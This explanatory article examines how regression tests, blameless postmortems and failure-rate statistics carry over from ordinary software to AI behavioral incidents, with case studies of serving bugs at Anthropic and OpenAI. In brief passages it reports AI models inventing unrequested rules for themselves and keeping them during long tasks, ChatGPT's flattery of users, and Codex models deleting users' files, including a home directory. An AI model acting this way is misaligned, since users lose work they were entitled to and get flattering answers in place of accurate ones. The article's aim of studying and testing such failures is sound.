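# Regression Tests and Blameless Postmortems Applied to AI Behavioral Incidents

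## Regression tests, postmortems and AI behavioral incidents

Software teams use regression tests and blameless postmortems to learn from failure. A regression is a change that worsens something that used to work or brings back a fault that had been fixed. To detect regressions, teams rerun a set of checks, called regression tests, on every new version of a program, and many teams add one for every bug they fix. A postmortem is a written record of a serious incident and of what the organization will do about it. A blameless postmortem explains why people's actions made sense to them at the time, and the organization punishes no one for giving an honest account.

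Regression tests and blameless postmortems come from ordinary software, in which developers write the instructions that the computer follows. AI developers now also use them for failures in which the program runs correctly but the model says or does something wrong. The best-known case is probably OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which ChatGPT flattered its users until OpenAI withdrew the update. Methods that work on ordinary code may or may not work on a case like that. Seeing how they work on an ordinary bug helps explain why.

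### From a bug report to a permanent test

SQLite is a small database program that other programs use to store and look up data in tables. A user reported a query that it handled wrongly, and the report became ticket number 1433. The query asked for rows in which a value from one table, t1, appeared in a short list. One entry on the list came from a second table, t2, so SQLite had to read from t2 before it could check the list. The optimizer, which plans the order of such steps, missed this dependency. According to a developer's comment in SQLite's *tkt1443.test*, the code looked for such dependencies in the wrong field of its internal record of the query.

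Most teams fix a bug like this in the same few steps. A developer first reproduces the failure by running the user's query on their own machine and getting the same wrong result. Without reproducing it, they couldn't tell whether a change had fixed it. The developer then finds the faulty lines and changes them, in this case so that the optimizer looks in the right field. Next, they write a test, a short file that sets up the tables, runs the query and compares the result with a correct answer they have written down. That comparison is the test's "oracle", the term testers use for whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. A careful developer checks that the new test fails on the old code before checking that it passes on the repaired code.

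The developer who wrote the test for ticket 1433 admitted that a simpler query would have exposed the bug. The user's own query went into the collection anyway, because it exercised so many parts of SQLite at once. (The same comment confesses to a typing error, which is why the test for ticket 1433 sits in a file with the number 1443.)

The test then stays in the suite. SQLite's *tkt1435.test*, which guards the fix for a neighboring ticket, is dated September 17, 2005, and was still in the source of version 3.46.1 more than seventeen years later. It has probably passed almost every time it was run, which is normal. A regression test becomes useful when somebody changes a distant piece of code and the old fault comes back.

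SQLite's developers have a rule that a bug does not count as fixed until they have added test cases that would exhibit it, and they say the rule has produced "thousands and thousands" of tests. Many of the project's check-ins record such additions. The check-in of June 27, 2007 adds a test for ticket 2470, and the one of December 14, 2008 adds the example from ticket 3359. The new cases go into one of two main suites. The first, written in the scripting language TCL, has 51,445 distinct test cases, and the second, TH3, has 50,362. Because the developers run many of these cases repeatedly with different settings, a full-coverage run of TH3 comes to about 2.4 million tests, and the long run before a release to about 248.5 million. SQLite has roughly 156,000 lines of code, and the project has 590 times as much test code.

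SQLite is an extreme case, and only some of its tests come from bug reports. Its developers also write tests to cover every branch in the code, and they spend most of their computer time for testing on fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or damaged input to see what breaks. They concede that the effort behind their full coverage would probably not be worthwhile for a typical application. The rule about bugs takes far less effort, and a small team can follow it.

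### How often fixes fail and old bugs return

One reason to require a test for something that has just been repaired is that repairs are less reliable than they look. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs that had surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected end users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, 39% were incorrect. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to explain some of this, since developers who had never touched the files in question wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

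A fix may repair one bug and introduce another. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) looked for such fixes among 2,630 code changes that had either caused or repaired 1,579 regression bugs in Linux, and found 60. In one case, a developer stopped a crash on two Intel graphics chipsets by restricting a range of memory. The change made Linux get the size of that memory wrong on a third chipset, and the repair for that introduced yet another bug. The driver's main developer wrote in the bug reports that he would like to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The whole sequence took 290 days.

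Sixty of the 1,542 repairs in this collection were bad, or about 4%. This is well below the range that Yin and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Xiao and colleagues could count a repair as harmful only if the new damage was also reported as a regression in the Linux bug tracker and they could trace it back to that repair. They did not try to identify a bug's origin when the repair covered several files and the bug report did not name the origin, so their 4% is better read as a minimum. They also attribute many of the bugs on these chains to a lack of regression tests for the changed code, since developers could not try each change on every kind of hardware.

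Later work on other software also found that fixes are risky changes. *Characterizing Regression Bug-Inducing Changes and Improving LLM-Based Regression Bug Detection* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 280 regression bugs in open-source Java projects and found that feature changes and bug fixes introduced them most often.

A much larger body of data comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzz tests on open-source projects. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, report that 77% of some 23,000 bugs in its records were regressions. The probability that a bug was a regression rose from 20% for the first bug reported in a project to 92% after a few hundred reports. Zhu and Böhme call a bug a regression if they could identify the code change that introduced it, so a mistake in a new feature counts even though nothing that used to work has become worse.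 The figures are good evidence that a mature program gets most of its new bugs from changes to its code, and hence a good argument for rerunning every test after every change. They don't measure how often a bug comes back after someone has fixed it.

Bugs also often go undetected for months after the change that introduced them. Keller and Meyers (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, analyzed 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports and found that bugs had a median lifespan of 324 days. Once OSS-Fuzz detected a bug, the median time to a fix was two days. Where they could identify the person who had introduced a bug, that person fixed it in only 45.9% of cases. Having someone else repair the code may be one reason so many repairs go wrong.

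The clearest evidence of fixed faults coming back is in security research, because analysts reconstruct the history of a flaw after attackers have used it. Stone (2022), a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, did this for a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that let the browser keep using memory it had already released, which attackers can exploit. The developers fixed the flaw thoroughly in 2013. They closed every path to it that they could find, including paths that the original report had not mentioned, and added a test. In December 2016, another developer removed the protection from one function while tidying up code in a change that touched 95 files. The flaw was open again for five years, and attackers were exploiting it by the time Apple repaired it in January 2022.

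The developers in 2013 had followed a rule like SQLite's exactly, but when Stone ran their test on the vulnerable version, it did not trigger the fault. The test took a path that extra safeguards from 2013 still blocked, while the fault had reopened through a different path. Five of the 80 tests in the same folder ran the function with the missing protection, evidently without triggering the fault. Stone had to work out a new way to trigger it.

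OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers, has a similar history. *CVE-2024-6387 openssh* (Benatto, 2024) says that a flaw first reported in 2006 returned in October 2020, when a developer revising the code for log messages accidentally removed a safeguard. The flaw's return came to light in 2024. In a comment on the case, SANS, which trains security specialists, said that old flaws come back "somewhat regularly" when developers add no test for the fix or no code comment explaining what a safeguard is for, but it gave no figure.

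Stone (2022) counted 18 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2022 before the vendor had a fix, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had patched before. For the whole year, Google (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 such flaws. Only two of Stone's nine came back because a later change had undone a good patch. The others were closely related to the old flaw, and in several of them the original patch had been too narrow. In Windows and the Chromium browser, for example, developers had blocked the route that the demonstration attack took but left the underlying cause in place. In iOS, they had added a check that a size was not too large but forgotten to check that it was not too small.

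These shares would be lower among ordinary bugs. Attackers search patches for incomplete fixes, so the flaws they use are a skewed sample. None of these counts can show how many recurrences regression tests have prevented, because a recurrence that a test catches before release produces no bug report. The security cases do show that repeating the exact reported failure is a weak check on a fault that can appear in more than one way.

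### The postmortem

A postmortem explains how a fault got past everyone and why it took so long to notice, which a regression test cannot do. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its large online services, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the causes and the follow-up actions. Google's teams decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers are a disruption that users notice, any loss of data, an engineer having to step in and undo a release, a slow recovery, or a failure of the monitoring that should have raised the alarm. Serious incidents rarely have one cause, so a good postmortem lists contributing causes, the conditions that together produced the event. It ends with action items, which are specific changes the organization commits to making, each with an owner. A very common action item is to add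 a regression test for the fault. Senior engineers review the draft before it goes to a wider audience. Postmortems are blameless to keep the record accurate, on the theory that people who fear punishment will keep quiet about what they did.

### How a language model differs from ordinary code

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The procedure repeats for each new token. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 at the start of an answer and "No" has a probability of 0.1, then on average one in ten users who type the same question gets an answer that begins with "No", and the rest of that answer follows on from there. It is therefore often more useful to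 ask how often a model does something than whether it does it. For unwanted behavior, the measure is the failure rate, which is the share of runs, over a stated set of prompts and settings, in which the behavior appears.

The probabilities come from a calculation that uses numbers, often billions of them, that developers set through training, not by hand. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the numbers until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior. In one part of it, the model learns to imitate example answers. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score (the reward signal), and the computer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may draw on user ratings, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of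 code runs.

Reward signals can have side effects. If users tend to rate flattery highly, a reward signal that draws on their ratings can make flattery more likely, even if nobody asked for it. There is no line of code for flattery that a developer could delete, but the developer can train again without the suspected reward signal and compare the results. This is an ablation, which means removing one component and measuring again to learn what it did.

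Two further layers surround the trained model. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before the user's text and can change without retraining the model. The serving software is ordinary code that routes requests to machines, runs the model, samples its output and manages its context, the text the model receives each time. Users see only the answer, so they cannot tell which layer caused a strange one, and at first the developer often cannot either.

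### What counts as a behavioral incident

A behavioral incident is an event in which a deployed or tested AI system acted in a way that its developer did not intend and that mattered enough to investigate. The definition includes tested systems because some of the most instructive failures happen in trials, before a system has any users. It is based on what the system did, not on the cause, because investigators usually still have to find out whether the cause lay in training, the system prompt or the serving software.

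An outage differs from a behavioral incident. InfoQ's *Bugs and Hotfixes*, a trade-press listing, describes how OpenAI traced crashes in the data infrastructure behind ChatGPT to two unrelated causes, one machine with silently faulty hardware and an 18-year-old bug in libunwind, a widely available piece of software. This was a hard engineering problem, but nothing in the description concerns what ChatGPT said to users. It is also obvious when a service crashes or stops responding, whereas a chatbot that has started to flatter people still answers promptly and produces no error messages, and its users may even like it.

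A low score on a benchmark is not a behavioral incident either. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, and a model that solves 60% of the mathematics problems in one has reached the limit of its ability, which is what the benchmark measures. If the next version solves only 40%, that is a regression and may well be worth investigating, but it is different from a model deleting a customer's files after being told to leave them alone. The distinction is less clear for everyday mistakes. Chatbots make them all the time, and somebody has to judge which ones "mattered enough", so two companies with the same logs could reasonably count different numbers of incidents.

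Once a developer has investigated an incident, the obvious practice to borrow from SQLite is the incident test, which is built from that incident and kept for later versions. In its simplest form, the developer saves the conversation that went wrong and sends it to each new version of the model. The test then needs an oracle to determine whether the new answer is acceptable. For free text, the oracle can be a fixed rule, such as a search for a forbidden phrase, or a person. Often it is a language model or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), and this kind of oracle is called a grader.

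### Six assumptions behind one test per bug

SQLite's rule suits bugs like ticket 1433 because six assumptions hold for them, which the project's developers don't need to state. All six are open to doubt when the software is a language model.

1. Developers can reproduce the failure on demand. Given the same tables and the same query, a faulty version of SQLite will make the same mistake every time. Ordinary code does have exceptions. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, name flaky bugs as one of the problems they met among 23,907 bugs, and programmers speak of a flaky test when it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code.

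2. A fixed check can tell right from wrong. A function that sorts the numbers 3, 1 and 2 must return 1, 2 and 3, and nobody has to read the result and form an opinion of it.

3. The failing input stands for the whole fault. If a program crashes on an empty file because a developer forgot one check, any empty file will serve as the test. Safari's developers found out how this can go wrong, and SQLite's have had a milder experience of it: in a forum thread, SQLite's *Unexpected output from the SELECT*, one of them explained that a new report was essentially an earlier problem over again, in the other of the program's two main routes for planning a query. What a test should stand for is the failure class, meaning the set of situations and outputs that count as the same failure as the one reported. A team can check whether a repair covers the class by means of held-out variants, which are members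 of the class that it keeps away from the people who build the fix and out of the training data.

4. The repair is local, and later versions inherit it. A developer who corrects one line can count on finding it in the next version, because the next version starts as a copy of this one and the line stays as it is until somebody edits it.

5. Nobody fits the product to the test. A programmer could get past the test for ticket 1433 with code that recognizes that one query and returns the expected rows, but any colleague who read the change would object. If the saved conversation from an incident finds its way into a model's training data, the effect may be much the same, and there is no suspicious line for a colleague to read.

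6. Rerunning is cheap. Before they submit a change, SQLite's developers typically run a quick selection of about 304,700 test cases, and it takes them a few minutes.

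## When the fault lies in the software around the model

Ordinary software practices ought to fit AI best when the model itself has not changed. If the model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same as last week and the answers are worse, the cause is probably in the serving software or the system prompt, which people write by hand and can change back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed postmortems of such cases, in September 2025 and April 2026. Both times, users complained before the company's own tests showed anything wrong.

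### Three bugs in August 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers in early August. These reports looked much like the complaints the company always gets, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. Its engineers found three unrelated bugs.

One was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers for conversations of up to a million tokens, and from August 5 its software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to them. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The errors were concentrated among some users, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, its follow-ups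 were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

On August 25, Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

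The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the sampling software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token.) They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Anthropic's code calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. When two tokens were nearly tied, the 16-bit and 32-bit calculations could rank them differently, and the software could then drop the most probable one.

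In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding. They believed they had removed the cause, so they took out the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together), this method could return completely wrong results. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

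Something similar happened in Safari, where a developer removed an old safeguard while tidying up. SANS's advice to leave a comment explaining what a safeguard is for would not have helped Anthropic, because nobody there knew everything the workaround did.

It was also hard to tell when the trouble was over. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, reported on September 9 that the company had resolved two bugs. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the compiler bug. Its engineers could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

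### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the new version, and releases it to a small group. These checks missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code and the model repairs it two steps later, a benchmark that checks only the finished program will record a success, even though the user saw the error and had to wait longer.

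The routing error was also small at first. Even if an evaluation had used the same routing as the public, and every misrouted request had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to miss amid the ordinary variation between runs. An evaluation that bypasses the live routing cannot detect misrouting at all, which is presumably why Anthropic promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public.

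Privacy rules made the investigation harder. Anthropic limits when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. There are good reasons for these limits, but they deprive engineers of the failing input, which SQLite's developers had from the start for ticket 1433. The bugs also overlapped, producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic-routing change, because it had looked routine.

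### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, covers another stretch of complaints. This time all three causes lay in the product built on top of the servers that run the model, and the servers themselves were working properly.

In Claude Code, a setting called effort controls how much reasoning the model writes out as it works through a programming task. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

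The second change, which Anthropic shipped on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. The software normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that each later turn includes a record of why the model made its earlier edits. The change was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the software did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. The model had less and less of its earlier reasoning to work from, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

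This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, helped hide it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. Afterwards they gave the faulty code to their automated reviewer, which found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the engineers already knew was there.

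The last change was an addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a command) and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the company released the instruction with the model on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

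### Tests for the six changes

Now that the causes are known, a developer can write an exact test for part of each problem. Anthropic says it has added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Its engineers also wrote a minimal reproducer (the shortest program that triggers a fault) for the compiler bug. The postmortems make the other tests in the table possible.

| Change | Exact test | What the test leaves open |
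|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Send short requests and check which kind of server handles them | How much worse the answers from the wrong servers are |
| Corrupted output | Search answers to ordinary English prompts for characters from other scripts | Wrong tokens that happen to be English |
| Faulty search for the most probable tokens | Run the reproducer on a TPU and compare the result with an exact search | Configurations that nobody tried |
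| Lower default effort | Check that the default is "high" | Whether "high" is the right default |
| Deleted reasoning | Resume an idle session, send several messages and check what each request contains | How much the missing reasoning harms the work |
| Limit on length | Check that the instruction is absent from the prompt | Whether some other instruction does similar harm |

The test for the compiler bug runs without a language model. It gives a sorting routine some numbers and checks which ones it returns as the largest, so it is as exact as any test in SQLite's suite. It has to run on the right hardware, because the reproducer gave correct results on ordinary processors. The check for stray characters also has an exact rule, but the corruption was occasional, so a few clean answers would not show that it was gone.

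A test for the deleted reasoning could easily have missed the fault. The software was meant to delete the reasoning once, so a test that sent one message after the idle hour would have passed. The fault appeared only from the next message on, and the person writing the test would have had to think of sending a second one. The test would also have to run on the public version, which is perhaps why Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use that version.

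The limit on length produces no wrong value for the developer to look for. Each answer could be acceptable even if answers were, on average, slightly worse than they would have been without the limit. Ablating the system prompt one line at a time revealed the problem. Anthropic has committed to continuing these ablations and to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

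Removing one line at a time can miss the cause when two lines both push the model toward answers that are too short, because the remaining line still has its effect. Testing pairs of lines would help, but a prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs. Anthropic says the length limit did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. It doesn't say how many tasks the 3% figure is based on or how much the score usually varies, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the figure is. But both models scored lower on the same evaluation, which makes a chance result less likely.

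Some users doubted that Anthropic had removed the instruction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief after the announced reversal and got better results by counteracting them. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the user's script countered five different habits at once. The wording the user quoted, "short and concise", differs from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so Anthropic may well have removed those limits and left other requests for brevity in place.

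### When the change is a tradeoff

Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, and the code worked as intended. Its evaluations had also worked, showing that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results in much less time. The company thought users would accept this, but later called it "the wrong tradeoff". A regression test that required "high" would have failed on March 4, and the engineer making the change would rightly have updated the test. Anthropic didn't know what its users preferred, and it could find out only by asking them or by trying the change on some of them first. Its new plans for such changes include gradual rollouts and a waiting period before full release.

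The limit on length is harder to classify. Anthropic deliberately chose shorter answers, but didn't know that they would reduce quality. OpenAI faced a similar choice in October 2026 and published the drawbacks. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, meant to make it briefer and less flattering. On OpenAI's set of health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI released it anyway. Because this was a new version of the model, the drawbacks may come from training rather than from an instruction that OpenAI could delete.

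### Telling software faults from trained behavior

The possible repairs depend on whether the fault is in the software or in the weights. OpenAI's investigation of its programming tool, Codex, found both kinds of fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, with the Codex team, 2025) reports no single large cause for several weeks of complaints. The team found a bug in the sampling software that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and expected to ship a fix within days. It also found that the model sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it. To address this, the team planned to improve future models and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits.

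The OpenAI team spent a week on the problem, removed more than 60 optional settings to simplify the system and tested every recent version of the program, but still missed an ordinary software bug. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces the bug to a security change released on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Commands that Codex started could run with different environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the system) from those in the user's own shell. Fitch explains that the bug gave no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds and on some setups. He reported it with a reproduction in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it that month. A test that starts a command from the release build and compares its environment variables with those in the user's shell would catch the bug every time on an affected setup.

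Anthropic made the same distinction in 2026, after users accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that the company had put hidden restrictions into the product to stop people from using its Fable 5 model to develop rival systems, and removed them after two days. Anthropic attributed other complaints to the model being too cautious. During a long task, it could make up extra rules for itself and keep following them when they no longer served any purpose. Anthropic is working on a correction for future versions and, for now, advises users to ask Claude to review its rules.

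Some incidents involve faults in both the model and the software around it. Willison (2026), who writes about programming with AI, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, the barrier that confines a program to part of the computer. The model then tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. The model made the error, but a sandbox could have contained it, and developers can check a sandbox with ordinary software tests.

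### Noticing that answers have become worse

Regression tests carry over well to all this software once somebody knows what went wrong, but noticing that something is wrong is much harder. When ChatGPT becomes slow, an alert goes off. OpenAI has automated the investigation that follows, and in just over three months its system tracked more than 1,700 investigations of slowdowns and other performance problems and found the root cause in over 600. A slightly worse answer doesn't set off an alert because the server still reports success, as Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out.

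Even an exact comparison of software versions may not show whether anything is wrong. Tibo and the Codex team compared the tokens that different versions of OpenAI's software had sent to the model over several months, and found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools. A strict test would fail on this difference, but the team needed further analysis to conclude that the newlines did not affect the model's performance.

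Outsiders have tried to measure quality themselves. During the Claude Code complaints, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had become more likely to edit before researching. InfoQ notes that her findings fit the causes Anthropic identified, although the postmortem does not confirm all of her findings. A single session could not have shown this shift, because a model sometimes edits early even when everything is working.

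No developer appears to have published a comparable postmortem between October and late November 2026, though some incidents could have prompted one. On October 27, OpenAI opened a status notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), without giving a cause. In November, Anthropic corrected faults that had charged customers for too much usage but, according to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026), did not disclose how long the faults had lasted or how many accounts they had affected.

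One complaint from this period remains unsettled. On October 24, a member of the Claude Code team who had just announced his departure asked publicly whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber", and the post had more than 900,000 views by the next afternoon. Tech Trenches compared the claim with LiveNerf, an open-source tracker that puts the same 78 hard questions to Opus 5.5 through Claude Code every day. LiveNerf showed no change through October 23, but it fixes the effort setting, so it would have missed the changed default of March 2026. When its score does move, someone still has to determine whether 78 questions are enough to tell a real decline from chance.

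## Testing a behavior that occurs only some of the time

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so running an incident test once proves little, whether it passes or fails. Programmers had a milder form of this problem long before language models existed.

### Flaky tests

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree, passing on some runs and failing on others with the same code. Only about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, but an average project had around 1,000 tests, so about 15 would fail before a release for reasons unrelated to the new code. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test, so real breakages were evidently less common than flaky failures.

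People stop trusting flaky tests. Some Google developers dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their own code had caused it. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* and found the same loss of trust. They also describe a worse mistake, in which the team blames the test when the feature itself misbehaves intermittently.

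Engineers therefore try to remove the randomness. It usually comes from something nobody wanted, such as two parts of a program finishing in an unpredictable order, so removing it may improve the product as well as the test. When Google's engineers couldn't remove it, they could mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. A separate tool quarantined the worst tests so that they didn't hold up a release while somebody worked on them. Micco admits that a 15-minute test needs 45 minutes to report a real breakage under the three-failure rule, and that a quarantine can hide a real bug.

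An incident test that used the three-failure rule would almost never report a problem. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, three failures in a row happen only once in 8,000 attempts. The rule treats a failure that disappears on a retry as a false alarm, but a language model's failure is real even if the next run passes, because a user would have received that answer.

### When the randomness belongs to the product

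Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model fully repeatable. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that answers can still vary because of the hardware and how engineers implemented the model.

Even if always choosing the most probable token did make the test repeatable, it would measure answers that most users never get. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. With the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also had 1.6% in the first test but reached 63.9% in the second, so the difference between the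 two models appeared only with random sampling. A single harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to count, and the grader's own mistakes may account for some of the increase.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, are even harder to test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that an agent fixing a software issue often takes more than 40 steps. When it fails, developers may not be able to tell whether the cause was a defect, chance or a problem in the environment. The paper calls for testing tools that log the random elements of a run so that developers can replay it, and says that current tools offer little support for this. A replay is very useful for finding out what happened but much less useful as a regression test, because a new version of the model has different probabilities and will soon depart from the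 recorded path.

### Counting failures

The alternative is to measure the failure rate. Suppose a model flatters people in 5% of its answers to a set of prompts. A single run then passes 95% of the time, and a team that runs the test 20 times before a release still has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no flattery. The team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

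The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every run is clean. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A team that sees no failures in 100 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, and 300 clean runs lower the bound to about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

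A good repair can fail a test that requires 300 clean runs. If a developer has cut the failure rate from 5% to 0.1%, at least one failure will still turn up in 300 runs about 26% of the time, and the team will reject a version that fails one-fiftieth as often as the old one. The team can allow one failure, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs is then about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 474 runs. The team has to choose that plan in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it extends the test only after seeing a failure.

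### Comparing two versions

A regression test has to show that the new version is worse than the old one, and that usually takes many more runs. Suppose the failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%. In 2,300 runs of each version, the old one will fail about 23 times and the new one about 46 times, though both counts vary by chance. For rare events, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, and the standard deviation of the difference between these two counts is √(23 + 46), or about 8.3. The expected difference of 23 is 2.8 times that standard deviation.

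That is just enough for a common standard. To keep false alarms at 5%, counting apparent improvements as well as apparent regressions, the team should react only to differences of more than 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of clearing that line when the rate really has doubled, it needs another 0.84. The sum is 2.8, and squaring it gives the 7.85 in the general formula:

runs per version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

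| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.2% | about 43,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A team that cares only about regressions can ignore apparent improvements, which reduces the 2,300 runs to about 1,800. Both numbers are far higher than in SQLite's practice of running each test once.

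A rise from 1% to 1.2% is almost impossible to detect with any practical number of runs. A team that compares each release only with the previous one could therefore miss five relative increases of 20% in a row, which together would raise the rate from 1% to about 2.5%. The team can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed older version or an absolute limit.

### Two hundred tests at once

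SQLite's developers keep every test they write, and a team that does the same with its incident tests might soon have 200. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a new version that is no worse than the last will still set off about ten of them. The chance of a release with no false alarms is about 1 in 30,000. Google's developers had about 15 such failures per release, which led them to ignore some real ones.

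The team can make each test stricter by dividing its 5% false-alarm rate by 200, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole suite at about 5%. Each test then needs about 6,000 runs per version to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate, so 200 tests need about 1.2 million runs of every new version.

The team needs fewer runs if it repeats only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh runs of both versions. This reduces the ten false alarms to about one every two releases. But a test must now catch a real regression twice. If it has an 80% chance of doing so each time, it has a 64% chance of catching the regression in both rounds, unless the team makes the second round larger.

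### More prompts or more runs

All these figures assume that each run uses a new prompt from the set the team cares about. The simplest incident test uses one saved conversation, and running it 2,300 times gives a precise failure rate for that conversation alone.

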